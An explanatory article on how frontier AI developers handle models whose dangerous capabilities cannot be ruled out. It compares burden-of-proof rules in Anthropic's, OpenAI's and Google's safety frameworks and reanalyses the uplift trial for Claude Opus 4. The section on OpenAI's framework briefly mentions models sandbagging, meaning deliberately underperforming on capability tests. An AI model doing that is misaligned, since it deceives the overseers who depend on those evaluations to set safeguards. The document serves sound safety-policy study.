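# Precautionary safety designations for AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out

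## What capability thresholds are and why doubt about them matters

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model had done well enough on tests related to weapons of mass destruction that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for these safeguards.

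A decision like this is a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as if it had reached a dangerous level of ability because the developer cannot rule this out, even though it has not confirmed it. A month later, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was putting safeguards in place for models it expected to reach a similar level. Both companies were working under rules they had written themselves.

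### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and commits it to a response if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and proposed the idea in 2023, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it.

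Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will apply safeguards Y. Painter, METR's policy director, said in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that a common explanation for dangerous-capability tests is that they set the triggers for such measures.

To write the promise, the developer starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the model to a catastrophe, such as a novice producing a known biological weapon with the model's guidance. It works out how capable a model would have to be to make that route possible, designs tests for that level of ability, and chooses safeguards to match. It also needs a fallback in case the model is ready before the safeguards are. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

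OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Claude Opus 4 came out gave two grounds for releasing a model. Either its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had applied the required safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

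### Thresholds, uplift and safeguards

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025), a guide to designing tests for dangerous capabilities, recommends that developers agree on the threshold while they design the tests and not reconsider it during the evaluation. This matters because a team with a finished model and a launch date has a motive to interpret a vague threshold leniently.

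The thresholds are vague. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3, covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry covers models that give a novice "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with what the novice could do with 2021 tools. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. None of the three companies defines its key term with a number, so a tester with a percentage score still has to judge whether it amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help.

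All three definitions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model may output a lot of biological information but provide little uplift if its users could have found the same material in a textbook. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline, and OpenAI's is fixed in 2021. If OpenAI had instead compared each new model with whatever chatbots the public already used, every small step would have looked harmless, even if the steps added up to a large increase in uplift.

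Safeguards are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of a model through the developer's service, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running a second system that blocks dangerous answers. Security safeguards protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, so even strong deployment safeguards offer little protection if the weights are easy to steal.

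Anthropic grouped its measures into numbered AI Safety Levels. The baseline, the ASL-2 Standard, included defences against opportunistic theft. The ASL-3 Standard, which the company first used for Claude Opus 4, has stronger security and deployment measures and is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

### Three possible verdicts

Ruling a capability out means showing that a model is below the threshold, and ruling it in means showing that the model has reached it. Testing may show neither, so the verdict can be below, above or undetermined.

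Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, to be "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold and kept it under ASL-2. If it had found a model above the threshold, it would have had to apply ASL-3. People can dispute the evidence for either finding, or think the threshold is badly drawn, but once they accept the finding, the if-then rule determines which standard applies.

When nobody knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the rule doesn't settle whether it needs the safeguards, so someone has to choose a default. Until the model's status is known, treating it as below the threshold exposes the public to the risk that it is dangerous, while treating it as above the threshold burdens the company and its customers with safeguards that may be unnecessary. The developer can also delay release and keep testing. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4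 as a precaution and released it while testing continued.

"Undetermined" describes the state of the evidence. Better tests can move a model out of that category, and weaker tests can put it there, even if the model itself doesn't change. Capable models are especially likely to be undetermined because, as the essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* explains, a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. When models begin to pass, the developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining firm evidence of danger. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. By February 2026, it was reporting the same problem with a different threshold, for the automation of AI research, where confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was "becoming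 increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two errors, and who pays for them

A developer that must choose safeguards while unsure of a model's capabilities can apply safeguards the model does not need or leave out ones it does need.

Unneeded safeguards cost the developer money and make the model less useful to customers. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs. It also called wrongly blocked requests "inevitable" with any filter of this type, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Biologists and others whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subject are most likely to notice. OpenAI said its own rule could lead it to delay a release, limit who may use a model, or switch off features. Some of the spending is still useful if the model turns out to be harmless. Anthropic said it acted early partly to get practice with the new protections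 before it had to rely on them.

A model without the safeguards it needs could help someone kill a great many people. Most of the harm would fall on members of the public who had no say in the decision and could not protect themselves by avoiding the product. Some of it would be irreversible, because a company can switch on a filter after release but cannot recall stolen weights. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for preparing ahead, writing that it was not acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

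Safeguards can be worthwhile even when the model is unlikely to be above the threshold. Let q be the probability that it is above the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would be expected to prevent if it is. Applying them is worthwhile when q × H is greater than C, or when q is greater than C/H. If H is a thousand times C, a probability just above 0.1 percent is enough. A developer that would bear only a fraction s of the harm, and considered only its own costs and losses, would wait until q exceeded C/(s × H). If s were one tenth, it would require ten times the probability at which the public would want it to act.

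Nobody has trustworthy values for q or H, so the formula cannot settle a real case, but it helps identify where people disagree. Critics of a precaution may think q is negligible, or they may doubt that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, which lowers H. They may also think C is larger than the company admits, particularly if dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out for each later model either and a temporary measure becomes permanent.

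### Why tests leave doubt

Better testing would shrink the problem, but the tests have limits that effort alone does not remove.

Capability thresholds are proxies for real-world danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that testers cannot observe whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with AI, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on related knowledge. Inferring from that result whether the amateur could build a weapon depends on what OpenAI called "hard-to-test assumptions".

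Tests also give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of it than the testers did. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

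Tests for dangerous capabilities often involve few participants or trials. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists large enough participant samples among the practices that make a threshold meaningful. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat ruling out a capability as a statistical test of whether k successes in n independent trials show that the true success rate is below some limit p₀. In the simplest case, every trial fails. If the true rate were p₀, the chance of that would be (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and 95 percent confidence requires this chance to be no more than 0.05. That takes 29 trials for a limit of 10 percent and 299 for a limit of 1 percent. Ten failures in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports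 of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

Doubt about a model's capabilities is harder to resolve when the harms are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output, where one rate is half the other. As both rates approach zero, a fixed number of trials with no harmful output provides almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true, while a single harmful output still roughly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

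### Timeline, September 2023 to December 2026

- **19 September 2023:** The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks.
- **15 October 2024:** Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard as a precaution.
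- **18 June 2025:** OpenAI announces that it expects upcoming models to reach High capability in biology.
- **10 February 2026:** Anthropic determines that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, and publishes a report on the model's sabotage risks.
- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0, which introduces regular Risk Reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.
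- **26 May 2026:** Anthropic revises its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **August 2026:** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appears, with a section on the updated thresholds.
- **5 November 2026:** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.
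- **10 November 2026:** Anthropic states in a securities filing that it has met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by what it expects from future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announces the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
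- **2 December 2026:** Anthropic (2026) updates its policy page, on which the newest version of the policy is 3.4, in effect since 8 July.

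## Writing the rule: who has to prove what

Whoever writes a safety framework has to decide who carries the burden of proof when nobody knows whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The developer usually runs the tests itself, so this decision also affects how hard the developer looks for those capabilities.

### Three ways to place the burden

Under a proof-of-danger rule, a developer promises to add safeguards only if someone shows that a model is dangerous. This avoids spending on protections that the evidence does not support, but it also lets the developer save money by not finding out whether the model is dangerous. If the developer starts testing late, runs few trials or makes little effort to bring out the model's full ability, the danger stays undetermined and the model goes on sale without the extra safeguards. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when a manager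 spends the testing budget on something else.

Under a proof-of-safety rule, the safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model does not need them. Because the safeguards cost money, the developer has a reason to test. Suppose that the safeguards cost 1 unit, that the model has a 5 percent chance of being over the threshold, and that thorough tests would clear a harmless model nine times in ten and never clear a dangerous one. Testing then saves an average of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86 units, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that much for it. For a later model, the chance of being over the threshold might be 50 percent, and the tests might clear a harmless model only one time in five. The expected saving drops to 0.1 units. As models get close to the threshold, it becomes cheaper to apply the safeguards without testing further.

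In that case, the safeguards protect the public if they work, but nobody learns whether the model is dangerous, which other developers and governments would like to know. A proof-of-safety rule also rewards weak tests, because a model that does poorly on a badly run capability test looks safe, so how strict the rule is depends on the standard of evidence it sets.

The remaining design has two cut-offs. A model that scores below the lower one needs no extra safeguards, a model that scores above the upper one does, and a model in between needs more study. The developer's incentives depend almost entirely on what it may do during the study. If it can sell the model without safeguards, it profits from every month the study takes, but if it has to apply the safeguards or hold the model back, it wants an answer quickly. A rule that sets no interim default and no deadline for the middle zone therefore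 works like a proof-of-danger rule, but with more paperwork.

### Anthropic's rule, step by step

Anthropic chose to require proof of safety. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since superseded, took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company released Claude Opus 4. Its default for doubtful cases had the same wording as in version 2.1, dated 31 March.

The procedure began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning that its gains on relevant tests matched those expected from training the older model with four times the computing power. It also qualified once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. Otherwise no further testing was necessary, although the Responsible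 Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order it anyway. This stage reversed the burden of proof, because a model that did not look like a large advance needed no proof of safety. But since each model was compared with the last *fully tested* one, a series of small advances would eventually add up to a fourfold rise and require further testing.

A notably more capable model went on to comprehensive testing. To keep it under the ASL-2 Standard, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even after the sort of improvements that a moderately resourced group could make to it, unless those improvements were surprising. The showing had four parts:

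- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to catastrophe and had not left out an important one.
- **Tests.** The results had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers also had to check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test.
- **Elicitation.** Researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers had to try to get useful results out of the model and fail. They had to work with versions that had no safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability.
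- **Forecasting.** Staff made an informal estimate of how much the scores would rise before the next full round.

The policy guards against tests too weak to reveal dangerous capabilities mainly through its elicitation requirement, which obliged Anthropic to try hard to bring out those capabilities even though it did not want to find them.

Staff then wrote a Capability Report, which had to make an affirmative case that the threshold was still sufficiently far away. A list of tests that had found no cause for concern was not enough. Anthropic had the burden of proof and also judged whether it had met it, since the report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for the "ultimate determination". They would generally ask internal and external experts for comments, but mostly to improve later assessments. The policy described consultation before the decision only for high-stakes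 issues, where it called such consultation "likely". If the two officers decided to deploy, they had to share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the trust had a vote on the decision.

If Anthropic could not make this showing, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would upgrade to the ASL-3 Standard and conduct a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next standard, ASL-4. Anthropic expected to use this clause and, in a footnote, warned of a possibly "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

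The follow-up assessment matters because a precautionary designation does not end the need for proof. Once Anthropic treated a model as over CBRN-3, it had to show that the model was sufficiently far from CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2025 the company had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards that a model would have needed if CBRN-4 could not be ruled out.

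### Why Anthropic gave up prespecified tests

Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on prespecified evaluations. Version 2.0 replaced them with the affirmative case because, according to the changelog, tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be "overly conservative" compared with the level of ability that is of concern. Anthropic's most accurate tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

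In the same revision, the company dropped its target of a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, along with its allocation of 1 percent of compute for elicitation. It now required only that testers match the effort expected of real adversaries and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. The company explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer should be. It also moved from full testing every three months to every six, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

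A fixed test stops being useful once models can pass it without being dangerous, and a developer that must still obey it will apply safeguards for no benefit. But a prespecified test also commits the developer to what counts as a bad result before it has seen any results, which is why *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* recommends setting thresholds at the design stage. With an affirmative case, staff can decide which evidence deserves the most weight after seeing the scores. Anthropic still specified some things in advance. It promised to publish, where possible, descriptions of the results that would indicate a model was no longer safe under ASL-2, and it set numerical cut-offs for some of its tests of Claude Opus 4, which informed the decision but did not determine it.

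### OpenAI: precaution permitted

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is closer to the design with a middle zone. It sets a low bar for testing, covering any new deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Each covered model first goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. A score above one of these is a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold, but it does not bind OpenAI to anything. Anthropic had given up such prespecified numbers.

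The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed under the indicative thresholds, the group may find that the model has not crossed it. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies with human participants. The framework has no default for a model that is still undetermined after the deep dive, and no rule on whether OpenAI may release the model during it.

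Some provisions do lean towards caution. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), the framework suggests better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on its true score. And if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. But this commits OpenAI only to begin preparing, and it is triggered by a likelihood, whereas Anthropic's commitment was triggered by the absence of proof. The framework allows OpenAI to treat a model as dangerous when its capabilities are in doubt, but does not require it to.

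OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reject their recommendations or decide without them. Unlike Anthropic's procedure, OpenAI's explicitly lets the board reverse a decision. A board committee on safety and security oversees the process.

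OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the Preparedness Framework's highest threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI used the discretion the framework allows and tightened controls on that basis. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported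 that the rewriting had begun. The existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied its Critical threshold to the model. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in development, that would require structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. Such a requirement would put more of the burden of proof on OpenAI, and earlier in a model's life.

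### Google: early mitigation and a second tier

Google DeepMind bases its rule on capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force from 22 September 2025 until version 3.1 (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

In presenting version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it routinely applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. It also described a risk assessment that starts with early-warning tests and ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Google's approach therefore makes some precaution routine. But this is weaker than a duty to treat an undetermined model as over the threshold, because Google can choose how early to act and which measures to use. It could also judge the risk acceptable without establishing whether the model has the capability, if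 it thought its existing protections were good enough.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as tiers below the company's red lines. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses a model against both the tracked and the critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A tracked level marks a smaller capability, so adding one is not the same as setting two cut-offs with a middle zone for weak evidence about a large capability. Testers can be just as unsure whether a model has reached the tracked level, in which case they need a default for that level too.

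The company still makes the decision. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the tracked levels and the stronger security standard that came with them, but finds the new governance section thin. It also says the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

How much doubt should be enough depends partly on how well the safeguards work. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the harm to expect if it is over and has no extra safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The precaution is worthwhile when

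p > C / (r × H).

With C = 1, H = 50 and r = 0.8, the safeguards would prevent 40 units of harm if the model were dangerous, so the developer should designate it once p exceeds 1/40, or 2.5 percent. Changing one number at a time moves the cut-off as follows.

| Change | C | H | r | Designate when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Safeguards cost three times as much | 3 | 50 | 0.8 | 7.5% |
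| Harm is ten times larger | 1 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.25% |
| Harm is ten times smaller | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Safeguards prevent a fifth of the harm | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Safeguards prevent almost nothing | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | Never |

As the last row shows, safeguards that do not work are not worth adding even to a model that is certainly dangerous, and it is better to withhold that model. A rule about capabilities therefore also needs a check on whether the safeguards work. The value of r also depends on other companies. If a rival sells an equally capable model without protections, attackers can use that model instead, and one developer's safeguards prevent less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote competitor clauses for that situation.

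Disagreement among experts about p is not in itself a reason to wait, because a developer can use the average of their estimates in the formula. Only the average matters, since the harm prevented rises in direct proportion to p. If the developer trusts two experts equally, and one puts p at 0.5 percent and the other at 10 percent, the average is 5.25 percent and the model should get the safeguards.

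We can use the same numbers to work out when further study is worth paying for. At p = 10 percent, a perfect test would be worth 0.9 units, because the developer would otherwise buy the safeguards and the test would save their cost in nine cases out of ten. At p = 1 percent, the developer would otherwise go without safeguards. The test would then prevent 0.4 units of expected harm at an expected safeguard cost of 0.01, so it would be worth 0.39. At p = 0.1 percent, it would be worth about 0.04. The rule should therefore have a middle zone around the cut-off that extends much further above it than below. At p = 1 percent, though, the test's whole value comes from avoiding harm. A company that would bear little of that harm gets only the expense of the test and the risk of an unwelcome result, so a rule that relies on voluntary testing will get too little of it in these cases.

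### What companies use instead of numbers

Estimates of H could differ by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is the minimum for inclusion in its framework, not an estimate of H. For the Critical threshold in biology, the framework refers to possible "millions of deaths". Raising H from thousands of deaths to millions would lower the cut-off by a factor of a thousand, from 2.5 percent to 0.0025 percent. These harms have not happened, so there are no past cases to narrow the range. An estimate would also have to include how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would have succeeded without the model.

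One problem with p is that the threshold has no exact location. Anthropic defined CBRN-3 by comparing what attackers with funding, up to a year and no initial expertise could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It conceded that this comparison "is hard to make in practice" and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Any figure for p therefore combines uncertainty about what the model can do with uncertainty about where the threshold is, and more testing reduces only the uncertainty about the model.

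Companies use proxies and verbal standards instead of the numbers, and leave the remaining judgments to named decision-makers. Anthropic kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI combines its indicative thresholds with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

Verbal standards can be laxer than they sound. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model on ASL-2 if it was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. Most people would call a 10 percent chance unlikely, but with the starting values above, safeguards become worthwhile at 2.5 percent, a quarter of that. OpenAI's phrase "appears likely" suggests a chance of more than 50 percent, which is over twenty times the level at which safeguards become worthwhile. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no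 level of assurance, and that the framework therefore isn't much of a commitment. If developers put a rough probability next to each such word, outsiders could dispute the figure and, once a model's results came in, see whether the company had kept to it.

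## Reading the evidence: Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 Standard to that model. It decided that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and kept it under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the tests behind both decisions in enough detail for outsiders to check part of the reasoning.

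### What Anthropic tested

The published evidence on the CBRN-3 threshold is almost entirely about biology, where Anthropic thought the consequences could be largest. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on risk analysis from the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic to assess nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

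Most of the biological tests were rule-out evaluations, which can help clear a model but cannot show that it is dangerous. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Anthropic concentrated on ruling out the need for ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. Its stated priorities did not include ruling out CBRN-3 capabilities in Opus 4.

Staff tested several snapshots of each model from different points in its training, including "helpful-only" versions without safety training. Some snapshots were better at biology than others, so the internal report for the decision-makers included every snapshot's scores, not just the final models'. A second team criticised the report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

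### The planning trial

The test closest to the threat model was a controlled trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants came from two outside contractors, and staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists only Anthropic as reporting such a trial.

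Scores averaged 25% ± 13% in the control group, 63% ± 13% among participants with Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% among those with Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported the uplift, which is each model's score divided by the control score, as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant, with or without a model, made critical failures.

Anthropic had used its threat analysis to set two thresholds for judging these figures. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

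Anthropic did not say how close to the 2.8 threshold a result could come before it called for precaution. It had treated Claude Sonnet 3.7's uplift of about 2.1 as below the line, so in practice its safety margin began somewhere between 2.1 and Opus 4's 2.53. Deloitte then updated its grading rubric, and Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's result in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5, well above the threshold. The published figures don't show whether it would have, but the grading was not precise enough to support a line drawn at 2.8.

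### How precise the uplift figures are

The groups were small, so chance could have moved the results a long way. Because uplift is a ratio, its uncertainty depends on the relative errors of two scores, which can be combined on a logarithmic scale. For Opus 4, the combined relative error is

s = √((13/25)² + (13/63)²) ≈ 0.56.

Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^0.56 (about 1.75) gives a range of 1.4 to 4.4. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 0.9 to 3.0. Both ranges include 2.8, so at first sight the trial could not rule out a higher value for either model.

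Anthropic did not define the ± when it reported the trial, so the meaning of these ranges is unclear. The ± could be the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed from each other; the standard error, which measures how far a group's average is likely to be from the true average; or a 95 percent margin of error, which is about twice the standard error. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic used "margin of error" for the ± in its results on how often the models refuse harmful requests.

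The table shows how the result changes, assuming nine people per group. The last two columns give the probability that the true uplift is above 2.8, as judged by someone who had no opinion about it before the trial. All the figures are rough because the errors are large and the groups are small.

| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4, 95% range | Sonnet 4, 95% range | Opus 4 above 2.8 | Sonnet 4 above 2.8 |
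|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8–3.6 | 1.2–2.5 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4–4.4 | 0.9–3.0 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.8–7.6 | 0.5–5.3 | 43% | 20% |

The ± figures are unlikely to be standard errors. In a group of nine, a standard error of 13 points means a standard deviation of 39 points. For a control group averaging 25%, that would require something like two people scoring 95% and seven scoring 5%, which is hard to reconcile with critical failures in every plan. In the Sonnet 3.7 trial, one group scored 57% ± 20%. If that group also had about nine members, a standard error of 20 points would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

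If the ± is a standard deviation, the trial fits Anthropic's decision well, since only Opus 4's range reaches the 2.8 cut-off. If it is a margin of error, Sonnet 4's range also extends just past the cut-off, but the two models can still deserve different treatment because Opus 4 is about seven times as likely to be above it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, whose ± is more than half its score. If the true control average were 22.5 percent instead of 25, Opus 4's uplift would be 2.8. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the control average would have to be 15 percent. The two models can be compared without the control group, and participants with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as those with Sonnet 4, with a range of 1.1 to 2.1 by the same method. The trial is therefore better evidence of Opus 4's advantage over Sonnet 4 than of either model's distance from the 2.8 line.

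In that comparison, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model, so the released model's uplift may have been higher than 1.70.

The trial was roughly the right size to clear a model like Sonnet 4 but far too small to clear one like Opus 4. Suppose that the ± is a standard deviation and that Opus 4's true uplift was 2.53. To have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that its uplift was below 2.8, Anthropic would have needed about 190 people in each group. For a model like Sonnet 4, with a true uplift of 1.70, about nine would have been enough.

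Reporting the uncertainty clearly would have taken much less effort. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a later study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, reports that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's because the tasks were different. The interval is also wide, but readers know what it means because the paper states the confidence level.

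### A danger line that no score could reach

A more basic problem was that the upper line, an uplift of 5, may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25 percent, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have had an uplift of only 4 (100/25), and an uplift of 5 would have required a score of 125 percent. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed this out three weeks after the release in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They added that 125 percent could make sense if scores could exceed 100, but that Anthropic had not given the range.

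Anthropic's earlier trials had the same kind of ceiling. The two control groups in the Sonnet 3.7 tests scored 24 and 27 percent, which limited the possible uplift to about 4.2 and 3.7 times.

The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic took the threshold from a different kind of trial. According to the system card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had worked out the figures of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" uplift trial. If 2 percent of unaided novices succeeded in such a trial, there would be room for a fivefold increase. Graders can give partial credit for a written plan, though, and people with internet access earned a quarter of the marks without Claude.

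Anthropic reused the real-world figures to be conservative, reasoning that a written test is a weak proxy because it leaves out hands-on skill, materials and persistence. That is a fair reason to think a written trial overstates the danger, but partial credit can also hide uplift. Suppose a plan had three independent steps and the scores were the chances of getting each step right. Going from 25 to 63 percent would then raise the chance of a completely correct plan from 1.6 to 25 percent, a sixteenfold increase. No group in the real trial produced a completely correct plan, so the trial doesn't measure this kind of uplift.

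Anthropic also gave an alternative version of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, and did not define it. Whether a model could have reached it depends on the definition:

- **The difference between the two scores.** With a control score of 0.25, the group with the model would need 1.05, or 105 percent, which is impossible.
- **The difference as a share of the higher score.** Ho and Berg suggested this reading. It explains why Anthropic paired 0.8 with 5, because a group that scores five times as much as the control group owes 80 percent of its score to the model. But then it is the same line, and just as unreachable.
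- **The average score of the group with the model.** Before the Sonnet 3.7 trial, Anthropic had committed itself to treating an average of 80 percent as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. Participants could reach that score, which would be an uplift of 3.2 with a 25 percent baseline. Opus 4 was 17 points short of it.

The third reading uses the word "uplift" loosely, but it is the only one under which the trial could have ruled a model in. It also has a lower mark of 50 percent. Anthropic had written that an average below this would suggest mistakes in several key steps. Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, below the lower mark, and Opus 4 scored 63 percent, between the lower and upper marks. The rubric had changed since the marks were set, so these comparisons are uncertain.

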